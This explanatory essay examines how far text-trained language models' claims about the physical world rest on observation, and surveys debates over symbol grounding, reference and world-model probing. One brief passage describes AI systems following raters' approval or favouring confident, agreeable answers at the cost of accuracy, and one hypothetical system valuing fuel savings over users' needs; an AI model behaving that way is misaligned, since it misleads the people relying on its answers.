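# Generative AI without observation: how far its claims about the physical world can be relied on, and what this means for alignment with human values

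## What it means for a claim to rest on observation

Generative AI systems produce text, code, images or speech on request. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people have written. Many of their answers to questions about chemistry, medicine and engineering are right, although a model that learned from text alone has never seen, weighed or heated anything.

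Water boils at about 85 °C on the summit of Mont Blanc. A mountaineer with a stove and a thermometer can check this. A language model can produce the same sentence without measuring anything, and the sentence looks the same on a screen whether or not its writer took a measurement.

### How a language model produces a sentence

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) in its vocabulary. In their running example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and a model with a toy vocabulary of four words gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

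Those probabilities come from pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers collect an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that the tokens that really came next become more probable. The quantity that this procedure drives down is the loss, which *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) writes in one line:

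$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t};\, \theta)$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*, *x<sub><t</sub>* is all the text before it, *θ* is the set of parameters, and *P* is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. If the next word in the text is "all", that position adds 0.82 to the loss (the negative natural logarithm of 0.44), and if it is "that", the position adds 2.53.

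Everything in the formula is text or a number computed from text. It has no term for a mountain or a thermometer. In Jurafsky and Martin's account, the "correct answer" in pretraining is simply the next word in the corpus. Suppose a web page contains a misprint and gives the boiling point on Mont Blanc as 58 °C. Training on that page makes "58" more probable, just as training on a correct page makes "85" more probable. Whether the model learns the correct figure therefore depends on the text, and it tends to do so where correct pages outnumber wrong ones. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) describes pretraining as distribution estimation, in which the model approximates the distribution of strings behind its training text. A model can therefore estimate well how often people write a figure and still give the wrong figure.

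A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering questions. Post-training closes most of that gap. In instruction tuning, developers run more next-token prediction on examples of instructions with suitable responses. Next, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes responses like it more likely. More recently, developers have added rewards based on a rule instead of a model of human preferences. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), the rule compares the model's output with a reference answer.

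Post-training hardly checks a model's answers about Mont Blanc against the mountain itself. The rater judges whether the answer looks right, and the reference answer is a figure that somebody wrote down earlier. Code is different because, when the reward comes from running a program against tests, training does compare the output with how the program behaves. But the comparison lasts only as long as the training does. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026), a philosophical preprint on what keeps such systems in touch with the facts, gives the example of a model that learned arithmetic against an automatic checker but still cannot establish whether today's figure is right.

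In the last step, generation, the system repeatedly draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the draw is random, a user who asks about Mont Blanc twice may get 85 °C once and 84 °C the next time, though neither the mountain nor the model has changed. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In the toy example, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A low temperature makes the answer more consistent but not more accurate, and a wrong answer is arguably more misleading when it is consistent.

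### Observation and testimony

A model's figures are still connected to the world, because a great deal of text records what people saw and measured. Late in the eighteenth century, the Genevan naturalist Horace Bénédict de Saussure climbed Mont Blanc with many instruments, and Linda Hall Library's *Horace Benedict de Saussure* lists the boiling point of water among the things he measured there. In the French science writer Figuier's 1870 account, the water took half an hour to boil, compared with 12 or 13 minutes at sea level in the same apparatus, and it boiled at 85 °C.

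Observation here means information that a system gets from the thing itself, through senses, instruments or experiments. Testimony is information it gets from what someone else has said or written. Saussure made an observation when he read a thermometer. Figuier repeated the reading in a book, and much later somebody scanned it. A model that learned from Figuier's page therefore has testimony, several steps removed from the thermometer. One digital copy of the page turns "Chamounix" into "Ohamounix", and software that misreads letters can also misread digits.

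People are in much the same position. *Grounding for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly distinguishes what a person experiences directly from what they hear from others or read in a book. Nearly everyone who knows anything about boiling water on Mont Blanc learned it from a book or a teacher. Relying on testimony is therefore not a fault in itself, but it matters what the testimony is based on and whether mistakes in it can still be discovered.

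Reynolds gives the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", which could come from a calibrated laboratory assay or from a text-only system that produces it because numbers like that are usual in such reports. The words and the conditions under which they would be true are the same in both cases. However, a different amount of lead would change the assay's reading, and calibration logs and later checks can expose a faulty instrument. The amount of lead in the sample has no effect on what the text-only system writes.

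According to Reynolds, such a system can still inherit some of the reliability of the people who wrote its training text, but only if those people corrected their errors against the facts and the effect of the corrections survives training. Propaganda does not meet this condition, because its writers revise it to suit the audience, though it also leaves strong, consistent patterns. Reynolds offers this as an analysis with predictions and reports no experiment, but the core of the analysis, that changes in the world cannot alter the parameters once training has ended, does not need one.

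Water boils when its vapour pressure equals the pressure of the surrounding air. At 85 °C its vapour pressure is 57.8 kilopascals, a little over half of normal air pressure at sea level. Around that temperature, an ordinary change in the weather can lower the air pressure by one kilopascal, which lowers the boiling point by roughly 0.4 °C. Memory is therefore enough to say that water boils at about 85 °C in a place where the air pressure is usually about 58 kilopascals, but not to give this afternoon's boiling point there to a tenth of a degree.

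### Three questions in the word "grounding"

Writers on AI often ask whether a model is "grounded", but they use the word in different senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five in *The Vector Grounding Problem*: a representation may be linked to a thing in the world, to sensory representations in the same system, to other words, to the understanding that two speakers share, or to a store of facts. Three questions matter most for judging a claim about the physical world, and they only partly match that list.

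One question is whether a model's words are about anything. Reference grounding is what connects a word or internal state to a particular thing, so that "Mont Blanc" in a model's output refers to that mountain. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) illustrates the doubt with apples: a model trained on language alone has never tasted or touched one and cannot sort apples from oranges, so it is unclear how its word "apples" could refer to them. This is a modern form of the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. The doubt is not decisive, since Coelho Mollo and Millière reject direct causal contact with the world as a requirement for reference, as *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) notes.

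Another is whether the claim follows the evidence. An answer has evidence grounding if it changes when the evidence for it changes and stays the same when the evidence does. This is easy to try. Tell the system that the barometer beside the pot reads 57.8 kilopascals, and it should answer 85 °C. Change the reading to 70.1, and it should answer 90 °C. Then change the name of the person who read the barometer, and the answer should not move. A system that outputs 85 °C every time fails, even though it was right on the first try. (The "epistemic grounding" in Coelho Mollo and Millière's list is something else, namely a link to stored facts. A system can look up a fact and then ignore it.)

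The remaining question is whether the system can check a claim itself, by taking a new reading or by making an intervention. An intervention means deliberately changing one thing to see what else changes, such as sealing the pot to see whether the boiling point rises.

Referring to a thing, measuring it and revising claims about it in response to evidence are separate abilities, and a speaker or system can have some without the others. A teacher in Lisbon who has never been to the Alps can refer to Mont Blanc, and will revise her figure for the boiling point of water at the summit if a friend there phones her with a barometer reading, but she cannot measure anything there herself. A digital probe in the pot measures well and its display follows the temperature, but it has no word for the mountain. A text-only model that answers "about 85 °C" is correct but cannot measure. Philosophers disagree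 about whether its words refer, and a single answer doesn't show whether it would respond to evidence. A reader who trusts a language model with a working probe attached is worst placed if the model keeps printing 100 °C because most texts give that figure. Reynolds calls this kind of connection "decorative" because the signs of measurement are present but the measurement constrains nothing. Calling a system ungrounded therefore conveys little unless the speaker specifies which of these failings is meant.

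The text-only model is also becoming a special case. Reynolds treats it as a limiting case that is useful as a baseline but doesn't describe language models in general. Many current systems accept images and sound, search the web, run code or operate laboratory instruments. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and reading the results. Its scaffold is the software around it that supplies prompts, tools and memory. Reynolds predicts that each addition helps with the tasks it is relevant to and does little for others. A web search brings more recent testimony if the page it finds is up to date. A photograph of a thermometer is a perceptual input, but it doesn't show whether anyone calibrated the thermometer. Running code gives the system a real observation, but only of how the code behaves.

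### What scientists ask of a claim

An observation is only a start, since instruments drift and observers make mistakes. Scientific method is a set of habits for catching such errors, as work on the boiling point of water shows. In the 1840s the physicist James Forbes reported that in the Alps the boiling point falls evenly with height, by one degree Fahrenheit for every 550 feet. To check this, Christie took a small boiler and a thermometer over the mountains of Savoy and Piedmont, as he describes in *On the Use of the Barometric Thermometer for the Determination of Relative Heights* (1846).

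Forbes's rule is a testable hypothesis because some possible observation would count against it. The rule predicts that the boiling point of water drops by ten degrees over a climb of 5,500 feet, so a drop of only five would be evidence against it. A discriminating test is one for which rival hypotheses predict different results. Boiling water on a beach can't discriminate between the rule and the belief that water always boils at 212 °F (100 °C), because both predict 212 °F there. Boiling it on a mountain can, because only the rule predicts a lower temperature. Christie went further and chose places whose heights other people had already determined well, so that he would know if his own figures were wrong.

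An observer compared his thermometer with the barometer at Geneva and found that it read about 0.59 °F too low. He suspected that the error would vary along the scale, so he compared them again at the Great St Bernard pass. There he found an error of only about 0.10 °F, and he adopted a correction that varied with temperature. This is an easy case of belief revision, which is a change of confidence in a hypothesis because of new evidence.

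Revising a claim after it has been refuted is usually messier. At several places the calculated heights were badly off, and one reading put the surface of Lago Maggiore far below any level it could have. Christie kept his method and blamed the distance between those places and his two reference stations. This would have been an excuse if he had stopped there, but he then recalculated without the reference stations, which could at least have shown his explanation to be wrong. He reported much better results for those places.

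Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when the sources are independent, meaning that their errors have different causes and so are unlikely to match. Christie found that two older formulas, one linking boiling point to air pressure and one linking pressure to height, together give 548 feet per degree, very near Forbes's 550. Forbes's rate also puts the boiling point of water at about 84 °C on a mountain of roughly 4,800 metres, within a degree of Figuier's figure for Mont Blanc. But a thousand web pages that repeat Figuier add no evidence to Saussure's one reading. Developers remove many duplicates from their training text, but the training loss does not distinguish a thousand retellings from a thousand measurements.

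Replication means that someone else repeats the work to see whether the result holds, as Christie did for Forbes. A text-only system can report a replication, but it would need a pot and access to a mountain to perform one like Christie's.

### Errors of fact and errors of value

People act on the output of these systems, and increasingly the systems act themselves, so the systems' mistakes affect what people care about. Value alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and the values of the people it affects. Jurafsky and Martin, like many engineers, use "alignment" for the preference stage of post-training, but a model can go through that stage and still act against the values of the people who rely on it.

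Suppose the cook in a high mountain hut asks an AI system how long to boil dried beans. If the system assumes that water boils at 100 °C, it will give the sea-level time, and the beans will be hard. This is an error about facts, because the advice served the cook's aim and the correct temperature would have fixed it. A different system might use the correct temperature and still recommend too short a time, because its training favoured saving fuel over feeding people properly. That error is about values, so no thermometer reading will fix it. When the source of a bad recommendation is unclear, one can supply the correct fact and see whether the recommendation changes.

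The two kinds of error can also contribute to each other. Human raters may prefer answers that sound confident or agree with them, and Reynolds points out that a system can follow its raters' approval closely while its statements become less accurate. A fault in the training objective then gives the user a factual error, such as a wrong temperature.

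## Deciding whether words learned from text refer to the world

Suppose a language model outputs the sentence "Water boils at 58 °C on Mont Blanc." Most readers would call it false, but it can be false only if "Mont Blanc" in the model's output refers to the mountain. Some philosophers and linguists deny that the words of a text-only model refer to anything. They think readers supply the meaning, as people do when they see a face in a cloud. Coelho Mollo and Millière call meaning that does not depend on anyone's interpretation "intrinsic meaning", and the dispute is about whether a model's words can have it.

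A photocopy of Figuier's page doesn't raise this question, because the words on it mean what Figuier meant by them. Language models mostly produce new sentences, which usually have no human author whose meaning they could keep.

### Harnad's dictionary and Searle's room

Stevan Harnad, the cognitive scientist who posed the symbol grounding problem, imagined someone who has to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. She looks up one character, finds a definition made of other characters, looks those up, and finds more characters. She can go on for ever without discovering that one of them means "mountain". As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

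1. A text-only learner has access only to words and to the relations between them.
2. Relations between words can connect a word to a thing only if some of the other words already have a connection to things.
3. At the start, none of the learner's words has such a connection.
4. Therefore none of them ever gets one.

The conclusion follows, and a model in pretraining fits the description of the learner, but critics doubt that relations between words need this kind of help. A dictionary is also a poor stand-in for a training corpus, because a corpus contains more than definitions. It includes logbooks, recipes and accident reports, whose wording depends on how things turned out.

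Harnad requires direct contact with only some of the things that words name. In *Vector Grounding* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings, he reports that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description, which he calls indirect grounding. But she must have learned the 1,000 words directly, by recognising and handling the things they name. If she learned those from definitions too, all her words would be connected only to other words.

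John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the older argument, and it is about understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those that come in. People outside take the replies for those of a Chinese speaker. The man follows the rulebook perfectly but still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole room might understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

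Whichever side is right in that exchange, whether the words refer to the world is a separate question. If the man in Searle's room sends out the Chinese name for Mont Blanc, he has no idea what it names, but it may still refer to the mountain because Chinese speakers use it that way. Searle and Harnad also disagree about the remedy. Searle thought that adding a camera would not help, because the man would only receive more symbols. Harnad thought a robot might succeed, provided it learned for itself to recognise and handle things and could pass for a person over a lifetime.

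### The octopus that overhears two castaways

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it becomes very good at predicting what each castaway will send next. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them.

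Small talk goes well. Then a castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus cannot give a suitable answer, because the question is about objects it has never perceived. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.
2. A system that learns from text alone encounters only the form of language, that is, the marks themselves and their patterns.
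3. Nobody can work out the meaning from the form alone.
4. Therefore such a system cannot learn meaning, and sooner or later its use of language will diverge from that of people who have.

The prediction about divergence has held up poorly. As Coelho Mollo and Millière note, current models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. A defender can fairly reply that a language model's training text contains many descriptions of levers, ropes and coconuts, while the octopus overheard only two people chatting. But this difference also makes the octopus a worse comparison for a language model.

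Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore consider a harder version in which the castaways never notice the switch. Many people still feel that the octopus's messages mean nothing. But the octopus's replies are stipulated to be perfect, so there is no failure to explain, and the argument depends entirely on the claim that nothing about meaning can be learned from form.

Bender made the charge more famous in a 2021 paper with Timnit Gebru and two other colleagues, which called language models "stochastic parrots". "Stochastic" means random, and the phrase describes a system that strings words together by probability without regard to what they mean. Generation does involve a random draw, as explained above, but the claim about meaning restates the conclusion of the octopus argument without adding evidence for it.

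Coelho Mollo and Millière reject the premise that form is separate from meaning. Caesar's "veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened, so the form of the sentence reflects the order of the events. A large body of text contains many such correspondences. Writers put "summit" near "lower boiling point" more often than near "higher boiling point" because water boils at a lower temperature at higher altitude, so a system that learns this pattern learns something that depends on how water behaves.

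This is a good objection to the claim that form carries no information about the world, but it does not yet show that the system's words refer. Tree rings carry information about dry summers without referring to them. Critics of the octopus argument have to explain what a language model has that tree rings lack, and they have given several answers.

### Meaning from a concept's role

In *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role among other concepts. Boiling, for example, is related to liquids, heat, vapour and pressure, and someone who has the concept can infer that lower pressure means a lower boiling point. If a model's internal states are related to one another in the same way, the model has an important part of what "boil" means. On this account, researchers can't tell from the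 training objective whether a model has learned meaning, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a thought experiment from the 1970s, shows the limit of this answer. On a distant planet, the rivers contain a liquid that looks, tastes and boils exactly like water but has a different chemical composition. Before the inhabitants know any chemistry, their concept of "water" has the same role as ours, yet their word refers to their liquid rather than to water. So a concept's role alone does not determine what the word refers to. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, as their title suggests. They defend the claim that models have meaning, and it takes a different argument to establish whether "Mont Blanc" refers to a mountain.

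### Reference borrowed from other speakers

In lectures in 1970, Saul Kripke observed that many people know only that Richard Feynman was a physicist or something of the kind. That description fits thousands of others, yet people who know nothing more about him still refer to him when they say "Feynman", because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, which raised the doubt about apples above, answers it in the same way. The text a model learns from has a history, and that history may be enough to connect the model's words to things.

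This reply faces a difficulty because Kripke required anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark breaks the chain that links the name to the emperor. Whether a language model intends anything is at least as controversial as whether its words refer. If intending requires a mind, the reply assumes that language models have minds, which is a harder question to settle. If it requires only a stable tendency to use the name as other speakers do, pretraining produces that tendency by raising the probability of the words that people used. A real parrot that squawks "Mont Blanc" lacks this tendency, because it cannot use the name correctly in new sentences.

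This reply requires the least of the model. Even a very small model's words would refer to the world if the model followed common usage. A user can't infer from this reply how much the model gets right.

### Reference from what training selects

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for something in the model itself. They circulated *The Vector Grounding Problem* in 2023, and Coelho Mollo and Millière published the final version in February 2026. The title comes from the fact that language models compute with vectors (lists of numbers) where Harnad's older systems used symbols. They argue as follows:

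1. An internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing, even indirectly, and if evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carries that information.
2. Text written by people gives some of a model's states information about the world.
3. Training keeps some of those states because the information is useful.
4. Therefore some of a model's states refer to things in the world, and the words they help to produce do too.

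The idea of being kept for a reason comes from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive. Some cells in the visual system likewise have the function of detecting edges, so if such a cell fires when no edge is there, it has made an error. Tree rings do not meet this condition, because no process kept them for the sake of recording rainfall.

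To support the claim about information, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people's thoughts about enriched uranium refer to it, even though hardly anyone has been near any. They suggest that a language model is one more link in the chain of testimony. In a later summary for a philosophy blog, they concede a substantial difference, which is that a text-only model depends on such chains for everything, while a person depends on them only for some things.

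Their main argument for the claim about selection comes from post-training. When raters mark down false answers, training favours internal states that help the model produce true ones, and whether an answer about Mont Blanc is true depends on the mountain itself. The argument's weak point is its reliance on raters, because a state that tracks what they believe about Mont Blanc would earn the same reward as one that tracks the mountain, wherever the raters are right.

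Philosophers illustrate this problem with frogs, which snap at small dark pellets as well as flies. A frog's brain state might therefore mean "fly" or only "small dark moving thing". Coelho Mollo and Millière regard such worries as misguided if one treats a theory of representation as a scientific theory. That seems too dismissive for language models, because the two interpretations lead to different predictions. If a model's state tracks raters' beliefs rather than the facts, it would lead to the popular wrong answer on questions where most raters share a misconception.

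Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can be enough by itself. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. Memorising every sentence about boiling at altitude would take many parameters, whereas a single state that tracks air pressure would help to predict all of them. Training should therefore favour states that track what the text is about, and experiments on a model trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello support this for the game's board. They do not extend the result to text in general, because Othello has fixed rules and most writing does not follow rules that strict.

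After reading the abstract of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper and skimming the rest, Harnad replied on Skywritings that they were discussing something other than what he had meant. For him, a word has direct grounding when the speaker can recognise and handle the thing it names, which no text-only model can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only links one internal representation to another, such as the word "apple" to an image of an apple, and does not explain what connects the image to actual fruit.

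An early version of their paper illustrated the objection with a device that records everything a person sees, hears and does. A model could learn to predict these recordings and connect every word to sights and movements, even though it had only ever received data. The example is effective against the view that adding pictures is enough, but less so against Harnad, who wants a robot that picks up apples itself.

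Other critics think the account makes reference too easy to achieve. Commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog summary, Wojciech Kryszak asked about PID controllers, simple devices that keep an oven or a motor at a set value. Engineers choose these devices' internal states because those states guide successful behaviour. If that is sufficient for reference, an oven controller refers to the temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this because they claim so little. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that they leave open whether language models understand anything. But reference would then no longer distinguish a language model from an oven controller.

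The objections persist. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them that the relation between representation and thing is what matters, but still considers the problem unsolved. Harnad and his critics mostly agree about what text-only models can do, but they disagree about whether reference requires an ability to pick things out or only the right kind of history, which a better benchmark score would not settle.

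### What people blind from birth know about colour

People who have never seen colour can still talk sensibly about it. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared them with sighted adults in *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021). The blind participants were less likely than the sighted ones to give "yellow" as the colour of a banana. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. The blind participants had evidently learned more than a list of phrases, and they must have learned much of it from what other people told them.

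When a person blind from birth says "red", the word still refers to the colour, so a word can refer to a property its speaker has never experienced directly. An argument that a model's colour words don't refer merely because the model has never seen red would wrongly imply that the blind person's don't either.

Harnad replies on Skywritings that a blind person learns about colour by building on other direct experience. She has handled bananas and felt the warmth of the sun, and these experiences give meaning to many of the words people use to explain colour to her. A language model has no such experience. This is a fair reply. The case of blind people shows that some words can be understood without direct experience of what they refer to, which Harnad accepts, but it cannot show that all words can.

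Text preserves much of how colours relate to each other. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, an early large language model, some colour names with their RGB codes (three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light). They then asked it for the codes of other colours, and Coelho Mollo and Millière report that it did well. But the codes are also text, so Harnad would say that GPT-3 had matched one set of symbols to another.

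### Seven differences between human and machine judgement

A more recent criticism focuses less on reference than on how judgements are formed. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) divides human judgement into seven stages and describes what a language model does at each one. It is a perspective piece that draws on other people's experiments and reports no new ones. The last column below is an assessment of how far tests could settle each claim.

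| Difference | People | Language models | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social experience | Start from text | True by design of text-only models; tests can show what they miss as a result |
| Parsing | Make out objects, people and intentions in a situation | Split text into tokens | True by design; tests can show which errors this causes |
| Experience | Use memories of events and an intuitive grasp of physics and other minds | Use statistical associations | Having no lived past is a matter of design; mistakes about physics are testable |
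| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own | Depends mostly on what counts as an aim |
| Causality | Reason with causal models | Rely on correlations | Testable, by changing causes and seeing whether the answers change correctly |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Have no such monitor and must always produce an output | Testable, by comparing expressed doubt with actual errors |
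| Value | Have an identity and real stakes in being right | Predict words and suffer no consequences | Mostly a question about responsibility, which no score answers |

Some of the comparisons are uneven. To illustrate the difference in grounding, Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a model that reads a transcript and mistakes a threat for a neutral remark, whereas a person would have heard the speaker's voice. But a person who had only the transcript would not have heard the voice either. For parsing, they compare all of human perception with tokenisation, which is only the first step of the model's processing. Any parsing a model does would have to happen in the layers after that step.

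Their broader argument is that a model only takes a random walk from word to word, and that nothing in the random drawing of tokens separates true continuations from false ones. They infer that models operate on regularities in text and have no representations of the world. They describe the drawing correctly, but the inference does not follow, because it leaves out how the model arrives at the probabilities it draws from. A weather program could simulate the atmosphere, compute a 70 per cent chance of rain, and then draw "rain" or "dry" at random. Its output would be random even though it contains a detailed model of the atmosphere. Experiments on a language model's internal states are needed to find out whether it contains anything comparable.

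The claim about metacognition has a similar weakness. A language model must always produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know." Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismiss such phrases as wording with no internal signal of confidence behind it. But if a system expresses doubt more often when it is wrong, its wording gives users information about its errors. They also recommend testing when a system expresses uncertainty or declines to answer, and whether its conclusions follow interventions. These tests are sensible, and they would be pointless if the structure of language models already guaranteed failure.

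Quattrociocchi and colleagues coin the word "epistemia" for the condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". A user gets a fluent answer and feels they know something, although nobody has weighed any evidence. The researchers insist that the condition persists however accurate the answers are. In their view, it also differs from trusting the wrong expert, because a language model has no beliefs that could deserve trust.

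The worry about users is reasonable, since fluent and confident speakers do seem more credible. But people often accept answers without weighing the evidence. An engineer can safely take the boiling point of water from a printed table without evaluating it, because the people who compiled the table checked it against measurements. For a language model without tools, it is often unclear whether anyone did such checking, which supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues. Their claim that generative systems have nowhere to test a statement does not fit well with an agent that runs its code and reads the error message, since that agent has done some checking. They consider such tools only a partial remedy, and warn that the tools can make answers more persuasive without making anyone responsible for them.

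### Why reference does not settle trust

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a model that sometimes hallucinates (presents false or unsupported statements as fact) can still have internal states that refer to the world, just as a cell can be an edge detector even if it sometimes fires when there is no edge. Accepting that "Mont Blanc" in a model's output refers to the mountain therefore gives no reason to believe 85 °C over 58 °C.

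Reliable prediction does not settle the question of reference either. In the 1870s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed a machine of wheels and pulleys that calculated the tides at a port for a year ahead. Sailors could rely on the resulting tables without deciding whether one of the wheels referred to the Moon. Similarly, a language model's being right about boiling points nine times in ten justifies some reliance on it for boiling points, but does not establish whether its words refer to the world.

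Reference does matter in practice when a system and its user use the same word for different things. Mont Blanc, for example, is the name of a mountain on the Moon as well as one in the Alps, and on the Moon there is almost no air pressure and liquid water would not last in an open pot. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the stranger possibility that a model's internal states divide up the world in ways that match no human concept. It is therefore worth asking the system which thing it is describing, for example by asking for the mountain's height and location, before checking whether the description is true.

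Even Harnad accepts that a model's words mean something to the people who read them. A cook in a hut on Mont Blanc can read "58 °C" as a claim about the water in her pot and check it with a thermometer. She can find out that the figure is wrong without knowing whether the model's words referred to anything.

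## Testing whether a model has learned how the world works

Suppose a language model gives 85 °C as the boiling point of water on Mont Blanc, and a thermometer confirms it. The model may have stored that figure, or it may contain something that tracks how air pressure falls with height and compute the boiling point from that. Either way, the answer for Mont Blanc is the same, but a stored figure wouldn't help with a mountain that nobody has written about.

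A world model is an internal representation of how a part of the world is arranged and how it changes. Researchers have looked for world models by examining an AI model's internal states, giving it new tasks, and scoring its answers to physics problems. These methods can produce conflicting results. For planetary orbits, examining internal states suggested that models had learned some of Newton's physics, but giving them new tasks suggested that they had not.

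### Reading internal states with a probe

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A probe is a small separate program that estimates some quantity from that vector. A linear probe does this in the simplest way, by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results:

$$\hat{s} = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

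Here *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>d</sub> are the numbers in the vector and *ŝ* is the estimate. The probe learns only the weights *w* and the constant *b*.

To look for air pressure in a model's vectors, a researcher could give the model the names of a thousand mountains and record the vector for each. She would fit the probe's weights on 800 of them, so that its estimates come as close as possible to the real pressures at the summits, and then test the probe on the other 200. The model's own parameters do not change. The 200 unseen mountains are essential because a probe with more weights than examples can fit almost any numbers, even random ones. Researchers often report the result as R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average.

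A more powerful probe might do better, but it could also calculate the pressure itself, and the researcher would wrongly credit the model with that calculation. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a linear probe and runs another on the model's raw input for comparison. It tests networks that predict the next state of a physical simulation. For a turbulent layer of gas, estimates of internal energy from the best network's vectors had a correlation of 0.83 with the true values, against 0.32 for estimates from the raw input. So the network had done part of the calculation. The estimates were still off by 37 per cent on average, which the correlation alone does not show.

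Even a very accurate probe shows only that a model's vectors contain the information. A probe might recover the air pressure on a mountain from the model's vector for it only because climbers write about oxygen there, and the model might never use that information when asked about boiling water. To find out, a researcher has to intervene by changing the vector to encode a higher pressure and checking whether the model's answer moves from 85 °C towards 90 °C.

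*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) offers less direct evidence, from models that learned to solve a puzzle cube. For each size of cube, the researchers gave 41 versions of a model different amounts of pretraining and the same post-training. Versions whose vectors gave a more accurate reading of the cube also did better at solving it. But extra pretraining could have improved the vectors and the performance separately.

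Another safeguard is to compare the probe's results with the model's behaviour, because a model could pass the probe and still treat an impossible action as likely. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) does this for models trained only on valid plans. It adds an impossible action to a plan and checks how much probability the model assigns to it.

### Othello boards and maps of the world

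The best-known probing experiment used the board game Othello. In a 2023 paper, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on transcripts that list only the squares where players put their discs. A move can flip several of the opponent's discs, so the list does not directly give the colours on the board. They used probes to recover the board from the model's internal states. When they edited those states, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the edited board, which showed that the model used the information.

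Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that Neel Nanda and colleagues got different probe results depending on whether they described the discs on an Othello board as black or white, or by whether they belonged to the player about to move. A failed probe can therefore mean that the researcher looked for the wrong description. In 2024 another group concluded that an Othello model had learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb rather than a single procedure for keeping track of the board.

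Vafa and colleagues also further trained Othello models to write out the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes, but the mistaken boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. The models had apparently kept the information needed to predict a legal move and lost some other details of the board.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to estimate latitude and longitude from ordinary language models' vectors for place names, and to estimate when historical figures lived from the vectors for their names. Writers tend to mention neighbouring towns together, so the text already contains a rough map. This makes it less surprising than it was at the time that systems that had only predicted text contained so much structure.

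A map also captures only part of what a world model should. It can place Geneva near Mont Blanc without showing what happens to water carried from one to the other. Vafa and colleagues point out that when several descriptions of the world can be read from the same vector, a probe can't show which one the model uses.

### A model trained on planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues instead tested what a model does when it has to learn something new from little data. They based their test on the history of astronomy. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them very well. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force, which also applied to problems that Kepler's geometry could not handle. The researchers wanted to know whether a model trained only to predict orbits could learn Newton's law.

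They simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting stars. Each solar system had one to ten planets, and each sequence contained 1,000 observations, taken either a week or six months apart. They trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. The model received positions as tokens, much as a language model receives words, with each axis divided into 7,000 bins about 2.1 million kilometres wide.

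The model predicted orbits very accurately, including those in solar systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

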